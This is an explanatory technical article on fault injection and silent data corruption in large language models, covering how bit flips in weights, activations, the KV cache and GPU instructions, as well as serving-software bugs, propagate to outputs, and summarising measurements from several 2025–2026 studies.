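# Fault injection in large language models: finding silent weight and activation faults with crafted inputs

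## How a language model produces text, and how a fault becomes a failure

Fault injection means deliberately damaging a computing system, in a controlled way, to learn what the damage does. In a large language model, the damage is usually a change to one number, either a weight (one of the billions of stored numbers that training produced) or an activation (an intermediate number that the model computes while it processes an input). Researchers run the damaged model and an undamaged copy on the same prompt, then compare the damaged run with the undamaged one, called the reference run. A test prompt is an input chosen or built so that this comparison exposes the damage.

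Hardware also causes such damage by accident. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation, manufacturing defects and ageing components as causes of silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that safeguards such as error-correcting memory miss. Such faults are rare on any one machine, but they add up in large services because a language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each token, and these services spread that work over many chips.

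### From the prompt to a score for every token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer, the embedding, replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers (3,072 of them in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model). The vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer blocks, and a final layer called the head turns the last vector into scores. *BUDDY* (2026), a paper on varying how many layers a model uses, gives the whole trip as one composed function, which in slightly simplified notation is

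scores = head(B_L(… B₂(B₁(embed(X))) …))

where X is the token sequence and B₁ to B_L are the blocks. The nesting matters for faults: whatever block 5 gets wrong is part of the input to block 6.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes what happens inside each of Phi-3.5-mini's 32 blocks. A normalization step first rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. Attention then computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, and mixes those tokens' values in proportion to the match. After a second normalization, the feed-forward part widens the vector from 3,072 numbers to 16,384, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 3,072.

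Attention and the feed-forward part each have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, so information can pass upward without going through the part. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe this as a stream for each token, to which every part adds something. Attention can move information from one token's stream into another's, while the feed-forward part handles one token at a time. A wrong number can therefore move up its own token's stream through the residual connections and enter other tokens' streams through attention.

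### Choosing the next token

The head's scores are the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Write uᵢ for the logit of token i and τ for a setting called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95, while raising τ to 10 makes the four probabilities nearly equal, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23.

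Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, here "all". Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding is deterministic, since the same model and context always give the same string, and that practitioners mostly avoid it because the text is generic and repetitive. For fault injection, determinism matters more than text quality, because if two healthy runs can differ by chance, a difference between a healthy run and a damaged one is weak evidence of a fault. Huang and colleagues therefore switch sampling off and take the top token at every step.

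Greedy decoding also hides small faults. Suppose a fault raises the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.1. The probability of "all" drops from 0.44 to 0.41 and that of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.37, but greedy decoding still chooses "all", so the text is identical. The logit of "the" would have to rise by more than 0.3 to change the word. Under sampling, the same fault would change the probabilities for every draw, but nobody could detect that from a single reply.

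### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

To produce a second token, the model appends the first one to its context and predicts again. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving several models at once, writes the probability of a whole output Y = y₁, …, y_T for a prompt X as a product:

P(Y | X) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

After the first token, the probability of each token depends on the tokens the model has already generated. A single wrong token therefore changes the model's input at all later positions, and the text can drift away from the reference even if the hardware works correctly from then on.

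Serving systems split the work into two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one or a few passes, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Recomputing the keys and values of the entire text at each decode step would waste a lot of computation, so the system keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that at each decode step, the new token's query attends to everything in the cache, and every layer then appends one new key and value.

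The cache can be very large. Li and colleagues give its size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, for L layers, H key-value heads (the parallel units of attention that store their own keys and values), D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, needs about 320 KiB per token at two bytes per number, or roughly 40 GiB for a context of 128K tokens. Any part of that memory can hold a wrong value, and the model reads it again at every step. A fault that lasts for one multiplication during prefill can put a bad key in the cache, which the model then uses until the reply ends. When Altenbernd and colleagues disabled the cache in four dense language models of seven to eight billion parameters, so that the models recomputed keys and values each time, fewer injected faults changed the output.

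Huang and colleagues divide prefill further. They build the cache from the prompt in one pass, then process the last prompt token separately to get the first output token, and they treat this second pass as a "first-token" stage. An error in the first pass mostly damages the stored context, whereas an error in the first-token stage directly affects the first word of the answer, which is often the whole answer in a multiple-choice test.

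### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault is active when it is producing an error and dormant otherwise.

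In a language model, a fault is an unintended change to a weight, an intermediate value or an operation, even if it has no visible effect. An error is the wrong internal value that results, perhaps a product of 1.3 where the healthy model computes 0.3. If the error carries through the remaining layers and makes the reply recommend the wrong dose of a drug, the result is a failure. In practice, a fault often doesn't produce an error, or an error doesn't produce a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach a system's external state, because the system overwrites them or never needs the part of the state that contains them.

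Other fields use these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, which roughly reverses the order. Huang and colleagues use "soft error" to mean a transient hardware fault, whereas the 2004 taxonomy uses it for the errors that such faults produce. Comparing papers therefore requires checking what the experimenters changed rather than relying on the label.

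Failure is hard to define for language models. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable", and free text makes this worse because two different replies can both be right. Researchers get around this by choosing something they can count. Altenbernd and colleagues count any change in the generated token sequence, whether or not the meaning changed. Huang and colleagues score the answers against benchmarks. A fault that makes the model reword a correct answer therefore counts as corruption in the first study but not in the second.

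### Silent and masked

A silent fault raises no crash, no warning and no invalid number. A masked fault has no effect on the output being compared. People run these two together, but they describe different things. A corrupted weight that turns a right answer into a fluent wrong one is silent without being masked, and it is the case that worries operators most. A memory error that the hardware logs, but that never touches the reply, is masked without being silent. (The 2004 taxonomy uses similar words in other senses: its "silent failure" is a system that delivers no output at all, and its "masking" is deliberate compensation by spare parts.)

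Whether a fault is masked also depends on what the tester compares. In the toy example above, the fault that raised the logit of "the" by 0.2 is masked if the tester compares words but visible if the tester compares logits. Something similar happened when Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Faults during decode left accuracy at 84.00%, the same as without faults, while faults in activations during the first-token stage lowered it to 79.35%. The decode faults may well have altered text, but the scoring used only the first generated token, which the model had produced before decode began.

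### What has to happen before anyone notices

In software testing, the conditions for observing a failure are known as RIPR: reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. Praphamontripong (2026), a set of course slides from the University of Virginia, gives the example of a loop over an array that starts at position 1 when it should start at position 0. The program's state is wrong as soon as the counter is set to 1. The result is wrong only if the skipped element affects it, and the tester finds out only by observing the part of the result that is wrong. Slides from George Mason University add that not every input will make a fault cause a failure.

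Three conditions must hold to detect a fault in a damaged model. The input must trigger the fault, meaning that the computation uses the faulty part and produces a wrong value. That value must then reach an output, and someone must compare the output with a reference.

A single artificial neuron can show how each condition fails. The neuron computes y = relu(w·x), where w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, and relu replaces any negative number with zero. Its weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), and a fault changes the third from 0.3 to 1.3.

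| Input x | w·x, healthy | w·x, faulty | y, healthy | y, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 3, 1) | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With the first input, the bad weight multiplies a zero, so no wrong value appears. (The exception is a weight corrupted to infinity, because infinity times zero gives an invalid number.) The second input triggers the fault and the sum is off by 1.0, but it stays below zero, so relu outputs zero either way. Only the third input changes the neuron's output, which becomes 1.6 instead of 0.6. Since 1.6 is an ordinary number, it looks wrong only to someone who knows the correct output.

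The real Transformers that Huang and colleagues tested mostly use a smoother function than relu, one that shrinks negative numbers without setting them to exactly zero, so an error there tends to shrink but seldom disappears. The closest real counterpart to the first row is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. A fault in an expert that receives no tokens is not triggered. In Phi-3.5-MoE, weight faults during prefill lowered accuracy on the science questions of the ARC benchmark from 90.43% to 89.77%. In the dense Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell about twice as much, from 85.20% to 83.82%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to idle experts, since only 20–30% of the experts were active on these tasks. This is plausible, but the mixture model is also much larger, at 41.9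 billion parameters, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of idle experts from that of size.

### The four outcomes of a trial

In an injection trial, researchers introduce a fault into one run and record separately whether the output changed and whether a check raised an alarm. Altenbernd and colleagues ran such trials on 1,000 prompts each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. They flipped bits in the activations that a randomly chosen layer had just produced, compared the generated tokens with those of a fault-free run, and recorded whether a numerical check on the layer had fired.

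| | Output unchanged (masked) | Output changed (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm (undetected)** | This reply is unharmed and nobody learns of the fault | Altered text reaches the user without warning |
| **Alarm (detected)** | The check has found a real fault that did not affect this reply | The operator can discard the reply and run it again |

Most of the faults injected into the four dense models were masked. An alarm on a masked fault is still correct. A fault in a stored weight remains for the next prompt, which may expose it. False alarms can only be counted in runs without a fault, and neither of the two checks under study raised an alarm in those runs.

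Without an internal check, a tester can look for faults only in the model's output. If a fault leaves that output unchanged, the test doesn't reveal it, however large the error was in the middle layers. But the tester can change the prompt, and the neuron in the first table shows how much that can matter. The same corrupted weight left the neuron's result unchanged on two inputs and more than doubled it on the third.

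## Which defects count as faults, and how they are injected

A fault can occur in a weight, an activation, an entry in the KV cache or a GPU instruction. It may last an instant or months, and its cause may be a worn circuit or a programmer's mistake. These differences determine which prompts can trigger a fault and whether the same prompt will trigger it twice.

### Where a fault sits and how long it lasts

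| Place | What goes wrong | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A stored number changes | Until someone repairs or reloads the model |
| Activation | An intermediate number changes | One pass through the model, unless the error enters the KV cache or changes a token |
| KV cache | A stored key or value changes | Usually until the reply ends |
| Instruction | The GPU computes a wrong result, or uses a wrong memory address | An instant, or as long as the circuit stays defective |

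A transient fault corrupts one computation and then disappears, whereas a persistent fault stays until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault comes and goes, although the defect that causes it remains. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how GPU defects affect training, describes one way this happens. A degraded transistor or wire delays a signal slightly, and the circuit then picks up the wrong value, but only at certain voltages or clock speeds.

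A particle strike on a memory chip is over at once, but a weight it corrupts stays wrong for every later prompt, so for a tester the fault is persistent. Hardware papers often call the same event a transient fault because they classify the strike rather than its lasting effect.

Tyagi and colleagues describe an intermittent defect by one number, r: the probability that it visibly corrupts a training step, given that the step uses the faulty circuit. At r = 1 the circuit is wrong every time. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one corruption in n uses is

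1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing the defect.

This formula fits real defects badly, because whether they cause an error depends on the data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. They replayed the exact workloads that had raised suspicion, and the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from 100% down to one in a hundred million. Synthetic stress tests, the usual way to check a GPU, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one defect to a matrix multiplication and, by rescaling the two input matrices, found that the corruption appeared only within certain ranges of values. An input outside those ranges would not trigger the defect, however many times it was repeated.

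### How often hardware corrupts data silently

Most published counts come from companies that train very large models. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, a run that used up to 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. (Tyagi and colleagues cite both figures, which date from 2024 and 2023.)

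Lei and colleagues ran a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's six incidents amount to roughly one per 3.5 million. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. The figures are surprisingly close, given that Meta counted interruptions and ByteDance counted incidents its detector confirmed. All of ByteDance's incidents came from faults that recur on the same devices, which points to defective chips rather than stray radiation.

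Meta (2025) reports on its engineering blog about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of bit flip, but gives no time span for either number. For chips already known to be defective, *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checked computation, or about one per 1,100 hours, measured on machine-learning accelerators during training.

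Testing new hardware is not enough, because only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked showed up before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. Apart from Meta's per-device figure, all these counts come from training, where a jump in the loss can suggest a fault, but a system that only answers prompts has no loss curve to monitor.

Error-correcting memory prevents only some silent data corruption. The common scheme corrects one flipped bit, detects two and may miss three or more (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). It also does not detect or correct errors that arise during computation or on unprotected links between components. In ByteDance's incidents, the memory had this protection and was not the source of the corruption.

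Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, and they can then aim for the ones that do the most harm.

### Faults in the serving software

Software bugs can make a model run the wrong computation even when the hardware works perfectly. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of two popular open-source programs for serving language models, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang. They searched for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage" and checked the reports by hand. Their statistics cover the 70 issues that developers had already closed.

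The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked valid. Of the causes, 30.6% were in the serving engine's logic, 25.5% in the code or settings for a particular model, 24.5% in kernels (the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic) and 19.4% in numerical precision. These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so some issues were probably counted under more than one cause.

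One of the bugs affected Google's Gemma 3 model in vLLM. Some of Gemma's layers should attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30% without any error or warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. Gu and colleagues show one faulty reply about the price of a sandwich order. In it, the model correctly computes the three items as $15, $3 and $2, but then adds 15 three times and gives a total of $100 instead of $29.

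Somebody noticed and reported each of the 90 errors, so the collection gives little indication of how many others go unnoticed. Software faults also complicate the reference run. Two healthy GPUs running the same faulty program will produce matching results, so the tester needs a second implementation. Gu and colleagues use Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library of model code, and have a language-model agent match its components to those of the serving program. Their tool then searches for the first component after which the intermediate values of the two implementations continue to differ. On a benchmark of 17 real bugs, it identified the faulty component in 80% of first attempts. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for hardware corruption, which may not cause a divergence in the same place twice.

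### Testing the definition on hard cases

Since a fault is by definition an unintended change, everything hangs on what the operator intended to run.

A hallucination by a healthy model is not a fault. A model that invents a court case may be working exactly as built, in which case a reference run gives the same false answer. But the text alone can't show whether a fault caused the error. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in model weights and called the resulting bad outputs hallucinations. At low error rates, most of these were fluent answers with faulty logic, which look much like a healthy model's mistakes.

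Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Neither result is a fault if the operator doesn't specify an order. But one vLLM bug came from keeping a running total in bfloat16. The rounding errors accumulated until an embedding model no longer matched its reference. The developers reasonably treated this as a defect, because the precision didn't suit the operation.

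Gu and colleagues draw the line between the two with an error ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is a component's output in the program under test, X_R is the reference program's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference output at full precision. The double bars denote the size of a difference, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means rounding alone can explain the deviation. For correct components, 99% of the ratios were at or below 1.41, while those for faulty components ranged from 3.13 to over 1,000. The threshold was set at 1.5.

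Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. If a provider deliberately quantizes a model without telling its customers, they get a different model from the one they expected, but the system has no fault. A test prompt may still reveal the change, and from outside it can look the same as corruption. Loading weights that are more precise than the operator requested, however, is a fault. In one SGLang bug, the operator had asked for an 8-bit model, but the program loaded 16-bit weights without quantizing them.

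Fine-tuning can be faulty when it fails to change the weights the model uses. The weight changes it makes intentionally are not faults. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. An optimization had merged the query, key and value layers into one but left the old layers in place. Fine-tuning then updated the old layers, which the model no longer used. Training finished without an exception, and the model behaved as before.

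**A wrong attention mask** counts as a fault because it changes which tokens each token may attend to, so the model performs a different operation from the intended one even if every weight is correct and every multiplication exact. Examples include Gemma's misplaced sliding window and an SGLang bug in which the mask for DeepSeek OCR 2 failed to update. Jahan and colleagues report that more than a third of attention-specific faults have silent or delayed symptoms, about twice the rate for faults in older kinds of neural network.

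### What one flipped bit does to a number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its scale and some mantissa bits that set its digits. For ordinary values it equals

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − b) × (1 + m/2ᵏ)

where s is the sign bit, e and m are the exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers, k is the number of mantissa bits and b is a fixed offset. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and an offset of 127. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has 5, 10 and 15.

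In bfloat16, 0.5 is 2^(126 − 127), so its exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In float16, the same flip changes the exponent field from 01110 to 11110, and 0.5 becomes 2^15.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes, in bfloat16 | 0.5 becomes, in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
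| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50390625 | 0.50048828125 |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the starting value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 fills the exponent field with ones, which both formats reserve for infinity and invalid numbers, so the fault is no longer silent. In a number of 2 or more, that bit is already set, so flipping it makes the number drastically smaller.

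In experiments on float16 inference, Huang and colleagues found that faults in the top exponent bit were by far the most damaging. They also ranked bfloat16 as more fragile than float16. Tyagi and colleagues came to the opposite ranking for training, using GPT-2 Small, a model of 124 million parameters, on simulated defective hardware. In bfloat16, 26.9% of the runs crashed and 6.3% finished with a changed quality score, compared with 16.7% and 11.0% in float16. An enormous value tends to stop a training run, which alerts the operator, while a less extreme one can let the run finish with a worse model and no obvious sign of a fault.

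### Injection through framework hooks

The simplest injectors work inside PyTorch, the library in which researchers usually run these models. PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any part of a model. Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, an injector that uses one hook to alter a weight just before a layer uses it and another to alter an activation just after a layer computes it. A configuration file specifies the fault's location, bit and timing (prefill, the first token or a particular decode step). An extended version flips bits directly in the memory that holds the KV cache. Injection adds only about 10–15% to the running time, so researchers can run many thousands of trials.

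LLMEI, a tool by Wen and colleagues, builds an error map for each weight matrix with one entry per stored bit, marks entries at random according to a chosen bit error rate, and flips all the marked bits in one operation. To do so, it has PyTorch read the floating-point numbers as integers, which made injection over 1,000 times faster than calling an outside library.

The bit error rate determines whether an experiment tests isolated faults or widespread damage. Wen and colleagues cite rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected data-centre memory and up to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation, and they test up to 10⁻⁴. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹² it would have 0.1 flipped bits on average, so usually none. At 10⁻⁴ it would have about 11 million, or one damaged weight in about 600. Results from the upper end are therefore poor evidence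 of what a single silent fault does. Their tool is also meant to imitate errors in on-chip memory, which holds a weight only briefly, but it damages the stored weights themselves.

Hooks are limited too, because they expose only a layer's inputs and outputs, and much of what can go wrong on a GPU happens in the computation between them.

### Injection into GPU instructions

NVBit is a tool that can insert code before or after individual machine instructions while a program runs on an NVIDIA GPU. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an injector built on NVBit with six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. A first run records which instructions the GPU executes. The injector then picks one instruction and a register that it reads, and flips a bit in that register when a second run reaches the instruction.

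One flip hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number and turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Other flips corrupted memory addresses, and in one case the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong place. Of 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. Many more flips crashed the program, mostly through illegal addresses or registers. An injector that alters only weights and activations can't reproduce address errors, so it can't measure what share of all hardware faults would be silent.

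The training study by Altenbernd and colleagues used NVBit to inject intermittent faults. Their code flips bits in an input register just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restores the register afterwards, which confines the damage to one computation. They rejected hooks because the resulting errors don't spread realistically, and chip simulation because it is too slow. They injected faults only into matrix multiplication because it takes up 42.8% to 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads. But the most heavily used circuits don't necessarily fail most often. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found that the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplication.

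### Gate-level simulation and the single-bit model

With both hooks and NVBit, the experimenter decides what a fault looks like, and most choose a single flipped bit. To find out what errors defective circuits produce, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates. In each simulation, they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs and compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The simulations took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing about 600 million wrong values in total.

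| Wrong value in memory | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Ordinary number with flipped bits | 48.31% |
| Infinity or invalid number | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers had a single flipped bit, so single-bit changes made up less than a fifth of all wrong values. The flips fell mostly on the low-order bits and least often on the exponent, whereas an injector that picks bits at random hits the exponent in proportion to its size. Wrong values also occurred in groups. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units, and the affected addresses repeated at regular intervals.

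An experiment that flips one random bit in one activation therefore produces too many huge numbers and leaves out zeros and groups of wrong values. A check for infinities and invalid numbers would catch only about 1% of the wrong values in this simulation.

The exact shares may differ in practice. Tung and colleagues suggest that many of the zeros appear because a fault stops the GPU from writing a result, leaving the zeros that were already in memory. A serving program that reuses memory without clearing it would leave old numbers there instead, which could be worse. The test programs did basic arithmetic rather than running a language model, and the simulated GPU had two processing units, while a real A100 has 108. All the faults were permanent defects in logic, and the simulated memory had error correction.

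A single bit flip is still a natural assumption for a weight in memory without error correction. Huang and colleagues give this reason for using it and add that a single flip is the smallest disturbance one can study. They also flipped two bits in the same weight, which lowered accuracy slightly further. But both experiments damage only one weight, so neither reproduces a circuit fault that corrupts a whole row.

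A compromise is to record realistic error patterns once and replay them in software. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in NVIDIA's H100 and collected over 6,000 error patterns, such as a three-by-three patch of wrong values in a matrix or an entire corrupted row. During training, they injected only the patterns that the chip's own checks had missed. However, they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones, which is hard to reconcile with the gate-level results that several of the same researchers published soon afterwards.

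*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) had already combined levels. It used a particle beam to learn how particle strikes affect a GPU's instructions, then injected those effects into scientific programs. Using only one of the two steps often overestimated the rate of silent corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) avoided simulation by training models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. The defects in these machines are real, but the researchers can't choose where they occur, and few others can get such machines.

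## How far an injected fault reaches the output

An error that starts in one block must pass through every block above it before it can change a token. On the way, some parts of the model shrink the error, others enlarge it, and a few do either, depending on its size.

### What happens to an error inside one pass

Normalization can do both. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every number in a vector by the vector's root mean square. Leaving aside the learned constants that models then multiply by, the formula is

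yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Suppose the healthy vector is (1, −1, 1, −1) and a fault changes the first number.

| Fault | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Adds 0.1 | (1.1, −1, 1, −1) | (1.07, −0.97, 0.97, −0.97) |
| Adds 1,000 | (1001, −1, 1, −1) | (2.00, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002) |

RMSNorm reduces the small error from 0.1 to 0.07 and barely changes the other numbers. It also reduces the error of 1,000 to 1, but it shrinks the other three numbers almost to zero, and the information they carried is lost.

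Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *ReaLM* when they injected errors into the matrix multiplications of two open Meta models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The most sensitive multiplications were the last in attention and the last in the feed-forward part, and the results of both go into a normalization step.

Residual connections also dilute small errors, because each part of a block only adds its output to the token's stream, which still carries the correct values that bypassed that part. But in models like Phi, nothing rescales the stream itself between blocks, so a huge wrong value stays in it and distorts the normalization in every later block.

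Functions with a bounded output range limit errors more reliably. Softmax, which attention uses to turn query-key matches into mixing proportions, produces numbers between 0 and 1 however large the error in its input. In models that calculate with 8-bit integers, converting a result back to 8 bits clips it to the 8-bit range. Xie and colleagues found that errors in the high bits of the keys therefore stop getting worse beyond a certain point.

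Wide layers also limit a fault's effect, because one wrong number among thousands adds little to each sum in the next layer unless that number is enormous. Greedy decoding picks a different token only if the error remaining after the last layer changes which logit is highest.

### How the stage of the fault changes the damage

Huang and colleagues made the broadest measurements of which faults reach the output. They used their injector, LLMFI, on three dense models: Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Their thirteen tasks were nine multiple-choice tests, two tests of school and competition mathematics, and two programming tests. They ran ten trials per question, each flipping one bit of a float16 number at a random place in a random block.

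Averaged over the three models, the faults lowered multiple-choice scores by at most 4.25 percentage points, on BoolQ, and scores on tasks with longer answers by at most 5.01 points, on the programming test HumanEval. The models solved only 42% of HumanEval without faults, so they lost about one in eight of the problems they could solve, compared with about one in twenty correct answers on BoolQ.

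The results for Phi show how much the timing matters (accuracy in percent):

| Stage of the fault | ARC, activation fault | ARC, weight fault | HumanEval, activation fault | HumanEval, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 85.20 | 85.20 | 54.27 | 54.27 |
| Prefill | 84.08 | 83.82 | 52.44 | 50.61 |
| First token | 81.76 | 84.34 | 50.00 | 49.39 |
| Decode | 85.03 | 85.20 | 53.82 | 53.42 |

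On ARC, as on BoolQ, activation faults do the most harm in the first-token stage, when the model chooses its answer. A weight fault in that stage does much less harm, because the bad weight processes only one token before the model answers. During prefill, the same weight would process every token of the prompt and leave errors throughout the cache. On HumanEval, weight faults do more harm than activation faults at every stage, probably because the weight stays wrong while the model writes the rest of the program.

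Xie and colleagues also found that prefill is more fragile than decode, both on a summarization task and on GSM8K. They attribute this to each new token relying mostly on the cache, which is largely built during prefill.

A model that performs poorly on a task can appear robust to faults. On XCOPA, a two-option test in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the three models averaged 55.72% without faults, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. No kind of fault lowered that average by more than 1.4 points. Huang and colleagues warn that results on such tasks mostly reflect noise.

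### Which layers are fragile

Huang and colleagues also injected first-token activation faults one block at a time. With Phi on ARC, accuracy stayed between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault was in any of the first 29 blocks, and fell to 80.16–80.39% when it was in one of the last three. The other two models also did worse when the fault was in one of the last three or four blocks. They conclude that later blocks correct much of an early error, but that too few blocks follow a late error to correct it.

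Depth had a modest effect. A fault in an early block lowered Phi's score by three to four points from the fault-free 85.20%, and a fault in the last blocks lowered it by about five, so most of the damage in this experiment had little to do with depth.

The type of layer mattered more. In the last block, the most fragile layer was down_proj, the matrix that shrinks the widened vector back to its normal size. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. The most robust layer was gate_up_proj, which widens the vector. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the layers' dimensions, because widening spreads an error over more numbers and shrinking concentrates it.

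Normalization probably explains more of the difference in sensitivity than a change of width does. In both models that Xie and colleagues tested, the query, key, value and output matrices of attention all keep the vector the same width, so a change of width can't explain why only the output matrix is highly sensitive. The normalization step that follows the output matrix can explain it. Both explanations fit down_proj, which shrinks the vector and also feeds a normalization step.

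### Bit position and number format

When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit in Phi's activations during prefill, BoolQ accuracy fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flips in every other position left it at 80.46% or higher. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, so a loss of 21 points there adds about 1.3 points to the average loss, close to the 1.29 points they measured for random flips of this kind. The two experiments don't fit together exactly, since flips in other bits also reduced accuracy, but the top exponent bit clearly accounts for most of the average loss.

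Chai and colleagues found the same peak when they flipped bits in the 32-bit registers of an A100 GPU. Flips in the top exponent bit silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 models and 24.2% with Llama 3.2. The rate stayed below 1% for low-order bits, and flips in the sign bit also caused far less silent corruption than flips in the top exponent bit. *LM-Fix* (2025), a paper on detecting flipped weight bits, supports this finding. The few flips that its detector missed were mostly in the lowest bits, and they left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, at its normal level.

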